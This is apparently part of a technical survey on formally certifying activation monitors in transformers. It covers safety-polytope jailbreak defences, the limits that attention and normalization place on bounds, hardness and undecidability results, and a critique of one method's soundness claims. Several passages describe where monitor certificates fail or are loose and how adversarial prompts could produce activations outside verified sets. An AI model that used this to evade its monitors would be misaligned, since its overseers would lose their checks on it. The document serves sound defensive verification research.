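The idea comes from Lindner and colleagues' theorem about decision-making systems. Suppose every form of harm is a linear function of a system's average features, and several systems are known to stay within the harm limits. Then any system whose average features are a weighted average of theirs is also within the limits, so the convex hull of the safe examples is guaranteed to be safe. But the standard algorithm for computing the hull of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions takes time proportional to $N^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$, which is infeasible when $d$ is 4,096.

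SaP uses a trained classifier instead, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The learned polytope can contain unsafe activations and exclude safe ones. It correctly classified 91% of held-out examples for Llama 2 7B and Ministral 8B, and 84% for Qwen2 1.5B.

SaP nevertheless worked well as a defence. It reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama 2, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, though Ministral's answers to attacks were sometimes incoherent.

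Checking the $K$ inequalities shows only whether the current activation is in the learned set. It does not show that activations in the set lead to safe text, or that no prompt produces an activation outside the set. The correction step also solves an optimization problem only approximately, so the corrected activation needs checking too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory.

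The polytope would at least give a verifier a convenient flagged region. The flagged activations are those that violate at least one inequality, so proving that the network can't reach any of them takes $K$ separate queries, each with the encoder attached to the end of the network. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that $K$ can be very small. They trained a separate detector for each category of harm and used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation using a few of 16,384 learned features. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, two inequalities worked best for 12 of 14 categories, and accuracy was between 94.9% and 99.0% in the 13 categories with results. On the base model, accuracy was as low as 80.6%. Uehara and colleagues tested on data similar to the training data and left adversarial attacks to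 future work.

They also tried cones, which flag every feature vector within a learned angle of some direction. The cones matched the harmful examples well, but their boundaries are curved, so linear programs cannot describe the flagged region exactly.

### Residual vectors that no prompt produces

To certify an MLP block by itself, a developer has to decide which input vectors the proof should cover, even if it is a plain ReLU block and the flagged region is well chosen. A box is the easiest set for a verifier to handle, but it usually contains many vectors that no prompt produces, and any of them can make the proof fail.

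Suppose the prompts of interest only produce vectors with $v_1 = v_2$, where both coordinates range from 0 to 1. The block has one unit, $\max(0, v_1 - v_2)$, and the monitor raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.5. The output is 0 for all of these prompts, so the alarm never goes off. But the smallest box that contains these vectors is the whole unit square, which includes $(1,0)$, where the output is 1. The verifier correctly returns a counterexample in the box, although none of these prompts produces it.

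The problem grows with the dimension. If a probe reads 768 coordinates, each between $-1$ and 1, and its weights all have the same size and form a vector of length 1, its score can reach almost 28 over the box. If the coordinates varied independently with a standard deviation of one third, the score's standard deviation would also be one third, so the box allows scores more than 80 standard deviations from the average. Real coordinates are not independent, and an attacker would look for extreme scores, but a bound this loose is little help in determining which scores prompts can produce.

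Normalization provides one input set that covers every possible prompt. Before the learned rescaling, a normalized vector has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, so it lies in a ball whose size is known without analyzing earlier layers. But this ball contains vectors in every direction. If the block has no constants $b_{\text{in}}$, any vector $v$ that turns a unit on has an opposite, $-v$, that turns it off, so every unit in the block is unstable. The skip connection also carries the original residual vector past the block. Normalization does not limit the size of that vector, so a probe on the residual stream needs a further bound on it.

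Developers could instead fit a smaller set to vectors recorded from real text. Ma and Wolfinger observe that many regions of a model's input space correspond to no meaningful or grammatical text. However, attackers can send meaningless strings of tokens, and the resulting vectors may fall outside that set. As with the Audi steering network, a run-time check could raise an alarm whenever this happens.

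A tighter set that is valid for all prompts has to be derived from the layers before the block. This is simple for a single-token prompt, because attention has no other tokens to average over and becomes a linear map. Ma and Wolfinger prove that, for such prompts, a transformer with piecewise-linear MLP blocks and no normalization is piecewise linear as a whole. But a developer could check all 100,000 single-token prompts by running them. With longer prompts, the vector that enters the block also depends on the other tokens through attention, so bounding it requires bounding attention in every earlier layer.

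## Why attention does not fit the polyhedral picture

Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt, so fixing which units are on and off does not make it affine. Proofs about attention are still possible, and exact for some input sets, but they need more than linear programs on polyhedra.

### One attention head

An attention head uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares token $i$'s query with the tokens' keys, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values:

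$$s_j = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_j\, W_V x_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In models that generate text, $j$ runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it.

Piecewise linearity fails in all three formulas:

- The attention score $s_j$ is a product of a query and a key. If both tokens vary, it is quadratic.
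- The softmax, which computes the weights $a_j$, uses exponentials and is not affine on any region.
- The output multiplies each weight by a value, and both depend on the same token.

A head with two tokens is enough to see all of this. Let the current token be $(u, 0)$ and the earlier token $(0, v)$. The query is a token's first coordinate, the key is its second coordinate, and the value is minus its second coordinate. The current token then has a score of 0 and a value of 0, and the earlier token has a score of $uv$ and a value of $-v$. The output is

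$$y = \frac{-v}{1 + e^{-uv}}.$$

With $u$ fixed at 1, this is the SiLU function from gated MLP blocks with its sign reversed.

The product is the main reason attention does not fit the polyhedral picture. Suppose a third token always has a score of 1. The earlier token scores at least as high where $uv \ge 1$. This condition holds at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but not at their midpoint $(0,0)$, where the product is 0. Any system of linear inequalities describes a convex set, so none can describe the set where $uv \ge 1$.

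The inputs that trigger a probe on a ReLU network often form a non-convex set too, but a verifier can divide that set into finitely many polyhedra. It cannot do so here because the boundary is the curve $v = 1/u$, and a finite collection of polyhedra has only finitely many flat faces. Any such collection either misses part of the set or includes points outside it.

### Layer normalization

Before a token's vector $x$ reaches the head, many models apply layer normalization:

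$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}} + b,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the entries, $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by the standard deviation is not.

If we ignore $\epsilon$, whether a linear probe on the normalized vector exceeds a threshold depends only on the angle between $x - \bar x$ and a fixed direction. When the vector has four or more entries, the vectors within a given angle of that direction form a round cone, which has no flat faces. A low threshold is worse, because the probe then flags everything outside a cone, and that set is not convex.

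Normalization also makes bounds computed one coordinate at a time very loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an example with the variance. If a vector in GPT-2 small can move by up to $\rho$ in any direction, the squared change contributes at most $\rho^2/768$ to the variance. A verifier that bounds the 768 coordinates separately allows all of them to change by nearly $\rho$ at once, so its bound on this term is 767 times as large.

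Holding the mean and variance constant would make the operation affine, but the proof would then cover only inputs with exactly those statistics.

### The polyhedra that remain

Su and Liu recover exact polyhedra by simplifying the head in two ways. They hold the keys fixed, and they replace the softmax with a hard choice, so that the head returns the value of the highest-scoring token. Key $k_j$ wins for every query $q$ that satisfies

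$$q \cdot k_j \ge q \cdot k_l \quad \text{for all } l.$$

These inequalities are linear in $q$, so the queries that select a given key form a convex polyhedron. If the values are also fixed, the output is constant inside that polyhedron.

The resulting division of the query space is a *power diagram*. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several sites. A power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance. Here the sites are the keys and the weight of $k_j$ is $\lVert k_j \rVert^2$, because

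$$\lVert q - k_j \rVert^2 - \lVert k_j \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot k_j,$$

and $\lVert q \rVert^2$ is the same for every key. The smallest weighted distance therefore belongs to the key with the highest score. If all keys have the same length, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

A short key can score lower than longer keys even when the query equals it. Take the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$. The query $(0.2, 0.2)$ equals the last key, but their dot product is 0.08, while the first two keys each score 0.2. The last key lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no query gives it the strictly highest score.

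Certifying a linear probe on such a head would be easy. For each key, one linear program determines whether any query in the input set selects it, and if so, the verifier checks the corresponding value against the threshold. But a prompt that changes the query usually changes some keys as well, which makes the inequalities quadratic, as in $uv \ge 1$.

### Counting the regions of an idealized transformer

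With several heads, the regions of a layer are the overlaps between the heads' cells. For $N$ tokens, each head has at most $N$ cells, so $H$ heads have at most $N^H$ overlaps. With 512 tokens and eight heads, this bound is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The exponent cannot grow beyond $d-1$ in a model of dimension $d$, because the cells are cones from the origin and only their directions matter.

Su and Liu extend the count to $L$ layers using tropical geometry, which studies functions built from maxima and sums. The largest possible number of regions grows in proportion to

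$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}$$

as $N$ increases and the other sizes stay fixed. To show that the exponent is attainable, they choose weights that map many regions onto the same box in every layer, much like the folding constructions for deep ReLU networks. For the dimensions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the exponent is 144. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then gives $10^{432}$ times an unknown constant.

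The count distinguishes queries only by which key scores highest. Comparing every pair of scores would also separate queries that have the same highest-scoring key but rank the other keys differently, and $N$ keys can have up to $N!$ rankings.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Attention makes a hard choice.
- Only one token's vector varies, and the context keys stay fixed.
- The model has no layer normalization, or its statistics are constants.
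- The MLP blocks use ReLU.
- For the upper bound, no boundary of a later layer covers an entire region of the earlier ones.
- For the lower bound, the MLP blocks are wide enough and enough heads have keys with at least two entries.

Real attention uses the softmax, but Su and Liu show that it stays close to the hard choice away from the boundaries. The token with the largest weight is always the one with the highest score. If it leads every other token by at least $\delta$, the softmax output differs from its value by at most

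$$D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between its value and any other. With 1,000 tokens, a lead of 10 keeps the error below 5% of $D$. With a lead of 5, the bound is 6.7 times $D$ and so tells us nothing, since an average of the values can never be further than $D$ from the winner's.

A proof about the idealized head can therefore be false for the real one. Suppose two tokens have values 0 and 10, and the first token's attention score is always exactly 1 higher. The idealized head always returns 0. The softmax gives the second token a weight of 0.27, so the real head returns 2.7, and a monitor with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm. Correcting for this error requires a large lead in score throughout the input set, which seems to be rare. Ataei could certify that one key dominates in only two of 6,480 tests on GPT-2 small, although each token's vector moved by at most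 2% of its length.

The region count is even further from a certificate, because it contains no information about which activations the regions produce.

### The query–key product is the hard part

Ataei studies the real softmax head with fixed weights. Each token's vector can be anywhere in a given convex set, and the task is to find the largest value of a linear score of the head's output. The central claim takes this form for a linear probe on one head.

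The softmax on its own is easy to handle. With two tokens, the first has a weight of at least 0.9 when its score exceeds the second's by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which is a linear condition on the scores. With more tokens, the condition on the scores $s_l$ becomes $\sum_{l \ne 1} e^{s_l - s_1} \le \tfrac19$. The set of scores satisfying it has a curved boundary, but it is convex, and solvers can optimize over it efficiently.

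Deciding whether an attention head's output can reach a threshold is NP-hard, even with only two tokens and fixed values, because the head multiplies query by key. Ataei proves this using the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Let the query token $p$ and the other token $r$ have coordinates between −1 and 1, and let their attention score be $p \cdot Qr$ for a matrix $Q$ built from the graph's edges. The score reaches its maximum at a corner, where every coordinate is −1 or 1, and that maximum is four times the number of edges in the maximum cut. The head's output rises with the score, so deciding whether the output can reach a threshold also decides whether the graph has a cut of a given size. The difficulty grows with the number of coordinates per token, not with the length of the prompt.

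Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every head where the score between the two tokens can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2. Any polynomial-time relaxation will therefore give loose bounds on some of these heads.

If the query is fixed, however, the exact answer is easy to compute. Let $c_j$ be the probe's score on the value of token $j$. The probe's score on the head's output exceeds $\lambda$ exactly when

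$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(c_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Each term now depends on only one token, so an algorithm can maximize the terms separately and search for the $\lambda$ at which the total is zero.

In the two-token head, suppose $u = 1$, $v$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The current token contributes $-\lambda$. The earlier token contributes $e^{v}(-v-\lambda)$, which for any $\lambda \ge 0$ is largest at $v=-1$, where it equals $e^{-1}(1-\lambda)$. The largest total is therefore zero at $\lambda \approx 0.27$, which is below the threshold, so the alarm cannot go off. Bounding the weight and the value separately cannot prove this, because it combines the largest weight, at $v = 1$, with the largest value, at $v = -1$, and gives a bound of 0.73, which is above the threshold.

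If $u$ can vary between −1 and 1 too, the input $(-1,-1)$ really does produce 0.73 and sets off the alarm.

Ataei also solves the case in which each token comes from an explicit list, such as the synonyms of a word. The algorithm solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate query. Twenty tokens with ten candidates each give $10^{20}$ possible prompts, but the algorithm needs only about 2,000 attention scores. This case matters for language models because real prompts are discrete. The algorithm applies directly only to heads in the first layer, since in later layers each token's vector also depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

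The results for one head are:

| What can vary | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|
| Attention scores within intervals, values fixed | Exact, by sorting |
| Tokens in boxes or ellipsoids, query fixed | Exact, in polynomial time |
| Every token within a list | Exact, in polynomial time |
| Query and another token in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score range between 1.12 and 2 | NP-hard to approximate within 1/200 of the output's range |

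The complexity for tokens in balls is still open when the query varies along with several keys or with the values.

### A tighter bound, tested on GPT-2

For the hard cases, Ataei develops a relaxation that tracks how attention weights and token vectors vary together. It treats every product of two unknowns as a new variable and collects these variables in a matrix. Attention scores and outputs are then linear in the matrix entries. For a real input, the matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. The relaxation keeps the first condition, which is convex, and drops the rank condition.

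Each softmax weight $a$ equals $e^{t}$, where $t$ is its logarithm. The condition $a \ge e^{t}$ is convex, so the relaxation includes it exactly. The condition $a \le e^{t}$ is not convex, so the relaxation instead requires $a$ to be at most the value of a straight line that lies above the exponential curve. The result is a conic program, which generalizes a linear program by also allowing certain curved convex constraints.

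The error of this bound shrinks with the square of the distance the tokens can move. The output's range shrinks only in proportion to that distance, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small movements. For bounds that use only the ranges of the scores and values, the error on some heads stays a fixed fraction of the output's range, however little the tokens can move.

Ataei compared the conic bound with CROWN and with α-CROWN, which optimizes CROWN's slopes, on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and five prompts. Each test covered the first five tokens of a prompt. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the output's range:

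| Query | Largest change, relative to token length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The errors are relative to the exact worst case when the query is fixed. When the query varies, they are relative to the worst input a search found, so the true errors may be slightly smaller.

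CROWN is looser because it relaxes one operation at a time and adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. Ataei proves that, for a single layer of operations, better slopes cannot remove this excess from the curved part of a function. Ataei measured the excess by subtracting the best linear approximation from some GPT-2 blocks and analysing what was left. The median predicted excess was a factor of 140, and CROWN's actual looseness closely followed the prediction.

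These gains take much more computation. The conic bound took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and a varying query, and 382 seconds with 13 tokens. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds with five tokens. The matrix has about 193 rows per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would need about 193,000 rows. A sparser version would grow only linearly with the prompt's length, but Ataei has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

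The input sets are also tiny. GPT-2's attention scores change sharply with small changes in the input, and when token vectors could vary by just 1% of their length, most heads were already in the range where every method tends to give loose bounds. Replacing one word with another normally changes its vector by far more than that. The variation is also applied after layer normalization, so these proofs do not have to bound that step.

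Conic solvers use rounded arithmetic, which can make a bound unsound. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's bound fell below an output that the head could produce in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore recomputes each bound from the solver's multipliers with a formula that is valid even if the multipliers are inaccurate.

### Cheaper repairs

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve the softmax step exactly, given an interval for each attention score and a fixed number for each token's value. To maximize the weighted average, their method sorts the tokens by value, sets the scores of the top $m$ to their upper limits and sets the rest to their lower limits. It tries every $m$ and keeps the best result.

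For example, suppose three tokens have values 2, 1 and 0, and each $e^{s_j}$ can range from 1 to 2. Setting $e^{s_j}$ to 2 for the $m$ tokens with the highest values and to 1 for the rest gives averages of 1, 1.25, 1.2 and 1 for $m = 0, 1, 2, 3$, so the exact maximum is 1.25. Bounding each softmax weight separately would give 1.5. With $K$ tokens, the method checks $K+1$ candidates instead of all $2^K$ corners.

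In tests on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, each pixel could change by up to 0.03. With 16 image patches, the method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With 49 patches, it certified 92.5%, compared with 46.5% for CROWN. With all ten digits and 16 patches, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can compute a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. Tightening it requires information about how the scores and values depend on each other. In the two-token head with $u = 1$, their method would still return 0.73 instead of 0.27, because it ignores that $v$ determines both the score and the value.

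The query–key product needs a different repair. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from two planes that lie above the product. If $u$ and $v$ range from −1 to 1, these are

$$uv \le u - v + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad uv \le v - u + 1.$$

At $(1,-1)$ the product is −1, the first plane gives 3, and the second gives −1. At $(-1,1)$ the two planes' values are swapped. An earlier verifier always used the first plane.

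A ReLU can select the smaller, and therefore tighter, of the two bounds at each point. The verifier relaxes that ReLU with an adjustable slope $\alpha$, as it would in an ordinary network. Each $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a weighted average of the two planes, and an optimizer searches for the best $\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues tested this on sentiment classifiers by changing the vector of one word at a time. On one-layer models, the optimized version improved little or not at all on the earlier verifier. On six-layer models, it proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large. The tested models, except the compact language model TinyBERT, used normalization that does not divide by the standard deviation.

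Developers could also replace the softmax with sparsemax, which computes weights of the form $\max(0, s_j - \theta)$, with $\theta$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Sparsemax is piecewise linear in the scores, so it has polyhedral regions, one for each set of tokens with non-zero weights. Ataei cites a 2023 result by Liao and colleagues that mixed-integer programming finds the exact worst case for sparsemax attention. But sparsemax removes only one of the three departures from piecewise linearity. The query–key product remains, and the maximum-cut argument appears to still apply, because the output still rises with the score while both tokens have non-zero weights. Developers would also have to train or adapt the model to use sparsemax.

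### Prompts of any length

All the results so far are for prompts of a fixed length. If the guarantee must cover prompts of every length, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case, however long it runs.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any prompt makes a given transformer produce a chosen output. For a monitor that flags this output, answering this question amounts to checking the central claim over all possible prompts. The paper proves that the question is undecidable for transformers with hard attention and position encodings that supply both a token's position and the sum of all positions up to it. The proof treats the prompt as a list of tiles and builds a transformer that checks whether neighbouring tiles match. An algorithm that answered the question could therefore decide whether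 a valid tiling of some size exists, which no algorithm can do in general.

That proof leaves the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settles it with a much simpler model that has two attention layers, ReLU networks and no position encodings. This model ignores the order of the tokens but can still count them. If all attention scores are equal, an attention head computes a plain average, such as the share of tokens that are the word "a". The next layer can then average, over all tokens, a value that equals this share wherever a second word appears and zero elsewhere. The result is the product of the two words' shares.

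Transformers of this kind can test whether the word counts in a prompt satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether some prompt passes such a test means deciding whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm solves it.

Undecidability rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and guaranteed to finish for every such transformer. Sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown" remain possible. The proofs also assume arbitrarily long prompts and arithmetic precision that is unlimited or grows with the prompt, while deployed models limit both.

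*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that the problem becomes decidable again if we limit either the prompt length or the number of bits per number. With a maximum prompt length, an algorithm can in principle try every prompt. For the hard-attention models above, the problem is then NP-complete if we measure running time against the maximum length itself. With a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer gives some very long prompts the same output as shorter ones, so an algorithm only needs to check prompts up to an exponentially large length. For general position encodings, this fixed-precision version is hard for NEXPTIME, a class that contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

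Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, verify short programs instead of analysing the transformer directly. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language of counting rules that describes many of the tasks transformers can learn. A rule might check that the text so far contains at least as many opening brackets as closing ones. Their tool translates a program into a form that an existing model checker can analyse for inputs of every length.

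This problem is also undecidable in general, but on 15 of 18 benchmark languages, the tool found a program and proved it equivalent to a given specification within 300 seconds. The tool builds programs from examples and specifications rather than from a trained transformer's weights, so its proofs do not apply to any particular transformer.

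## Certificates for internal quantities in whole transformers

Bounds on a single attention head or MLP block take its possible input vectors as given, but in a whole transformer the earlier layers determine them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work to a certified activation monitor. It starts from a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer, and bounds attention patterns inside GPT-2. The same method can also bound probe scores.

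### Zonotopes that can multiply

A *zonotope* is a set of the form

$$\{c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_q g_q \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_j \le 1\}.$$

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ plus fixed vectors $g_j$, called generators, each scaled by an adjustable factor $\alpha_j$. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes how verifiers push such sets through a network layer by layer, as interval arithmetic does with boxes. Unlike a box, a zonotope records which coordinates move together, because several coordinates can depend on the same $\alpha_j$.

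Attention multiplies queries by keys, which creates products of factors such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2$. A *polynomial zonotope* allows these products as terms. A *constrained polynomial zonotope* also allows equations between the factors, so it can represent the constraint that attention weights add up to 1.

Suppose queries and keys are single numbers. The query is $1 + 0.4\alpha$, the leading token's key is 2, and a challenger's key is $1 + 0.1\beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −1 and 1. If we bound the two attention scores separately, the leader's can fall to 1.2 and the challenger's can rise to 1.54, so the challenger might win. Subtracting the polynomials keeps the shared query shared:

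$$(1+0.4\alpha)(1+0.1\beta) - 2(1+0.4\alpha) = -1 - 0.4\alpha + 0.1\beta + 0.04\,\alpha\beta.$$

This is at most $-1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.04 = -0.46$, so the challenger always loses.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same calculation to real heads. If the challenger's score minus the leader's is $c + a\cdot\alpha + \alpha^{\top}H\alpha$, where $\alpha$ now lists all the factors, it is at most

$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + \sum_{k<l} 2|H_{kl}|.$$

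The diagonal terms count only if they are positive, because a squared factor is never negative. The bound is sound but can be loose, and in the example the true maximum is −0.54. The calculation doesn't involve the softmax, since the token with the highest score always has the largest weight. GPT-2 normalizes its vectors before computing queries and keys, so its scores are not exact polynomials and the bound needs an extra error term.

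### Three questions about a head

The method answers three questions about a head's attention weights over a whole set of inputs:

- **Top-k stability.** Do the same $k$ tokens always receive the largest weights? Most of the experiments use $k=1$.
- **Evidence mass.** Do certain chosen tokens always receive at least a share $\tau$ of the attention between them?
- **Entropy.** How concentrated does the attention stay? Entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight and largest if all tokens have equal weight.

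The evidence-mass question has the same form as the central claim about monitors. If we treat the attention weights as the activation and raise an alarm when the chosen tokens' share of attention drops below $\tau$, the flagged region is a half-space.

Knowing that the weights add up to 1 can show which token has the largest weight. Suppose the first token's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's is between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest.

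### Reaching the later layers

The input set is a ball around one prompt, in which every coordinate of every token's embedding may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The calculation for a head in the first layer starts directly from this set.

Pushing the set through one layer at a time fails for later layers because each nonlinear step adds error terms, which the next layer's attention then multiplies together. On a four-layer toy transformer with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this approach certified top-1 stability for 12.5% of queries in the third layer and none in the fourth.

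Zhang and colleagues instead treat all the earlier layers as one function and linearize it once, at the original prompt:

1. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later vectors with respect to the embeddings.
2. Multiply its columns by $\varepsilon$ and use the largest ones as generators. For GPT-2 small and an eight-token prompt, they keep 128 of 6,144.
3. Add a remainder to cover the columns they dropped and the error of the linear approximation.
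4. Compute the queries, keys and scores of the target head from this set, and run the three checks.

On the toy transformer, this raised the rates for the third and fourth layers to 95% and 85%.

For a linear probe, the method would reduce to one gradient and one remainder. If $s(x)$ is the probe's score and $x_0$ the original prompt, then every $x$ in the ball satisfies

$$s(x) \le s(x_0) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla s(x_0)\rVert_1 + R, \qquad R = \varepsilon \max_{z}\,\lVert \nabla s(z) - \nabla s(x_0)\rVert_1,$$

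where $z$ ranges over the ball and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The gradient takes a single backward pass, so the difficulty lies entirely in $R$. In a ReLU network, $R$ is zero as long as the ball stays inside one activation region. GPT-2 has no such regions, so $R$ is almost never exactly zero.

### What the method certifies in GPT-2

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues labelled two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, they certified that head 0.10's most-attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences, but they could certify this for head 0.1 in only one sentence (1.7%). At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the rates were 95% for head 0.10 and 0% for head 0.1,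 and at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ both were 0%.

They overstate in calling this difference invisible to inspection of single inputs, because head 0.10 showed the expected pattern on all 60 unchanged sentences and head 0.1 on only 36. Still, head 0.1 lacked a certificate for at least 35 of those 36 sentences. A certificate can be missing because the bound is loose rather than because the head is unstable, but the bounds in this layer are fairly tight at these radii, so the difference is probably real.

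This table gives the share of top-1 queries that each method certified. The "not broken" column gives the share for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound method could certify:

| Model and layer | $\varepsilon$ | Zhang and colleagues | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Not broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
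| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 83.1% |

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The samples are small, with five eight-token prompts for the first two rows, one for the third, and three for GPT-2 medium, where each prompt took about 2,700 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the attack results mainly to the Jacobian columns they drop.

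They also applied the method to whole models. For GPT-2 small, they report that the predicted next token stays the same throughout the ball for 98% of 50 prompts at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002.

A head can be stable without being important. In a toy model with two heads per layer, the task required attention to follow a marked token. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the method certified 97% of one head's queries and 72% of the other's. Removing the more stable head left accuracy under attack at 100%, while removing the other lowered it to 90%.

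### Estimates in place of proofs

A certificate is valid only if $R$ is large enough for every point in the ball. Zhang and colleagues only estimate $R$ beyond the first layer. They compute the gradient at 30 sampled points, take the largest difference from the gradient at the original prompt, and enlarge the result with an allowance for curvature and a safety factor.

This can go wrong, for example, when the score is $\max(0,\ 1 - 100\,|x - 0.5|)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, which three ReLUs can compute. The score is zero except for a narrow spike around 0.5, where it reaches 1. Thirty random points all miss the spike about 74% of the time. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimate of $R$ is zero whatever the safety factor, and the resulting "bound" on the score is 0. Trained transformers may rarely have spikes like this, but a proof has to rule them out.

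Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call all their certified results sound. One of their arguments is that a bound without sampling is always available:

$$R \le 2L\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of input coordinates and $L$ limits how much the earlier layers can stretch a change. On the toy transformer, the sampled estimate was never more than 1.33% of this fallback bound. The paper concludes that soundness holds by construction, but this does not follow. The true remainder and the estimate both lie below the fallback bound, but the estimate could still be smaller than the true remainder.

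Using the fallback bound itself would give valid proofs, but probably very few. $L$ is a product with one factor per layer, and on the toy transformer these factors range from 9.4 to 25.7. For the fourth layer at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the fallback bound is 124.68 and the sampled estimate is 0.061. This model's normalized vectors have eight entries, none larger than $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ before rescaling, so an error allowance of 124.68 does not exclude any value an entry could take.

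Their other argument is empirical. They tested final outputs of GPT-2 small and BERT-tiny, a 4.4-million-parameter text classifier, on 150 prompts at three radii each, and no attack overturned a certificate. But they had already adjusted the method's safety factor in response to such attacks. At a factor of 1.5, attacks overturned two GPT-2 certificates, so they raised it to 2, which lowered the certified rate at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ from 54% to 40%. Adjusting the factor this way is a sensible way to calibrate an estimate, but it does not make the estimate a sound bound.

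Some of the published figures also conflict with the claim of soundness, because a sound method cannot certify a property that an attack has broken. In the toy transformer's fourth layer, the method certified 34 of 40 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, although only 32 survived the attack. In GPT-2 small's first layer at the same radius, it certified evidence mass for 85.4% of 480 queries, but only 44.8% survived. Zhang and colleagues present the GPT-2 result as a strength, but at least 195 of those certificates are false unless the two percentages measure different things. The discrepancy is more serious because the first-layer analysis does not use a sampled remainder.

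The first-layer top-1 results have the best support because they rest on the polynomial bound and their rates on GPT-2 never exceed the share that survived attack. The results for later layers and for whole models are better described as calibrated estimates.

### A ball around one prompt

Even a strict proof about these balls would establish very little about other prompts. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The usual radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the smallest distance and 1 to 2% of the median.

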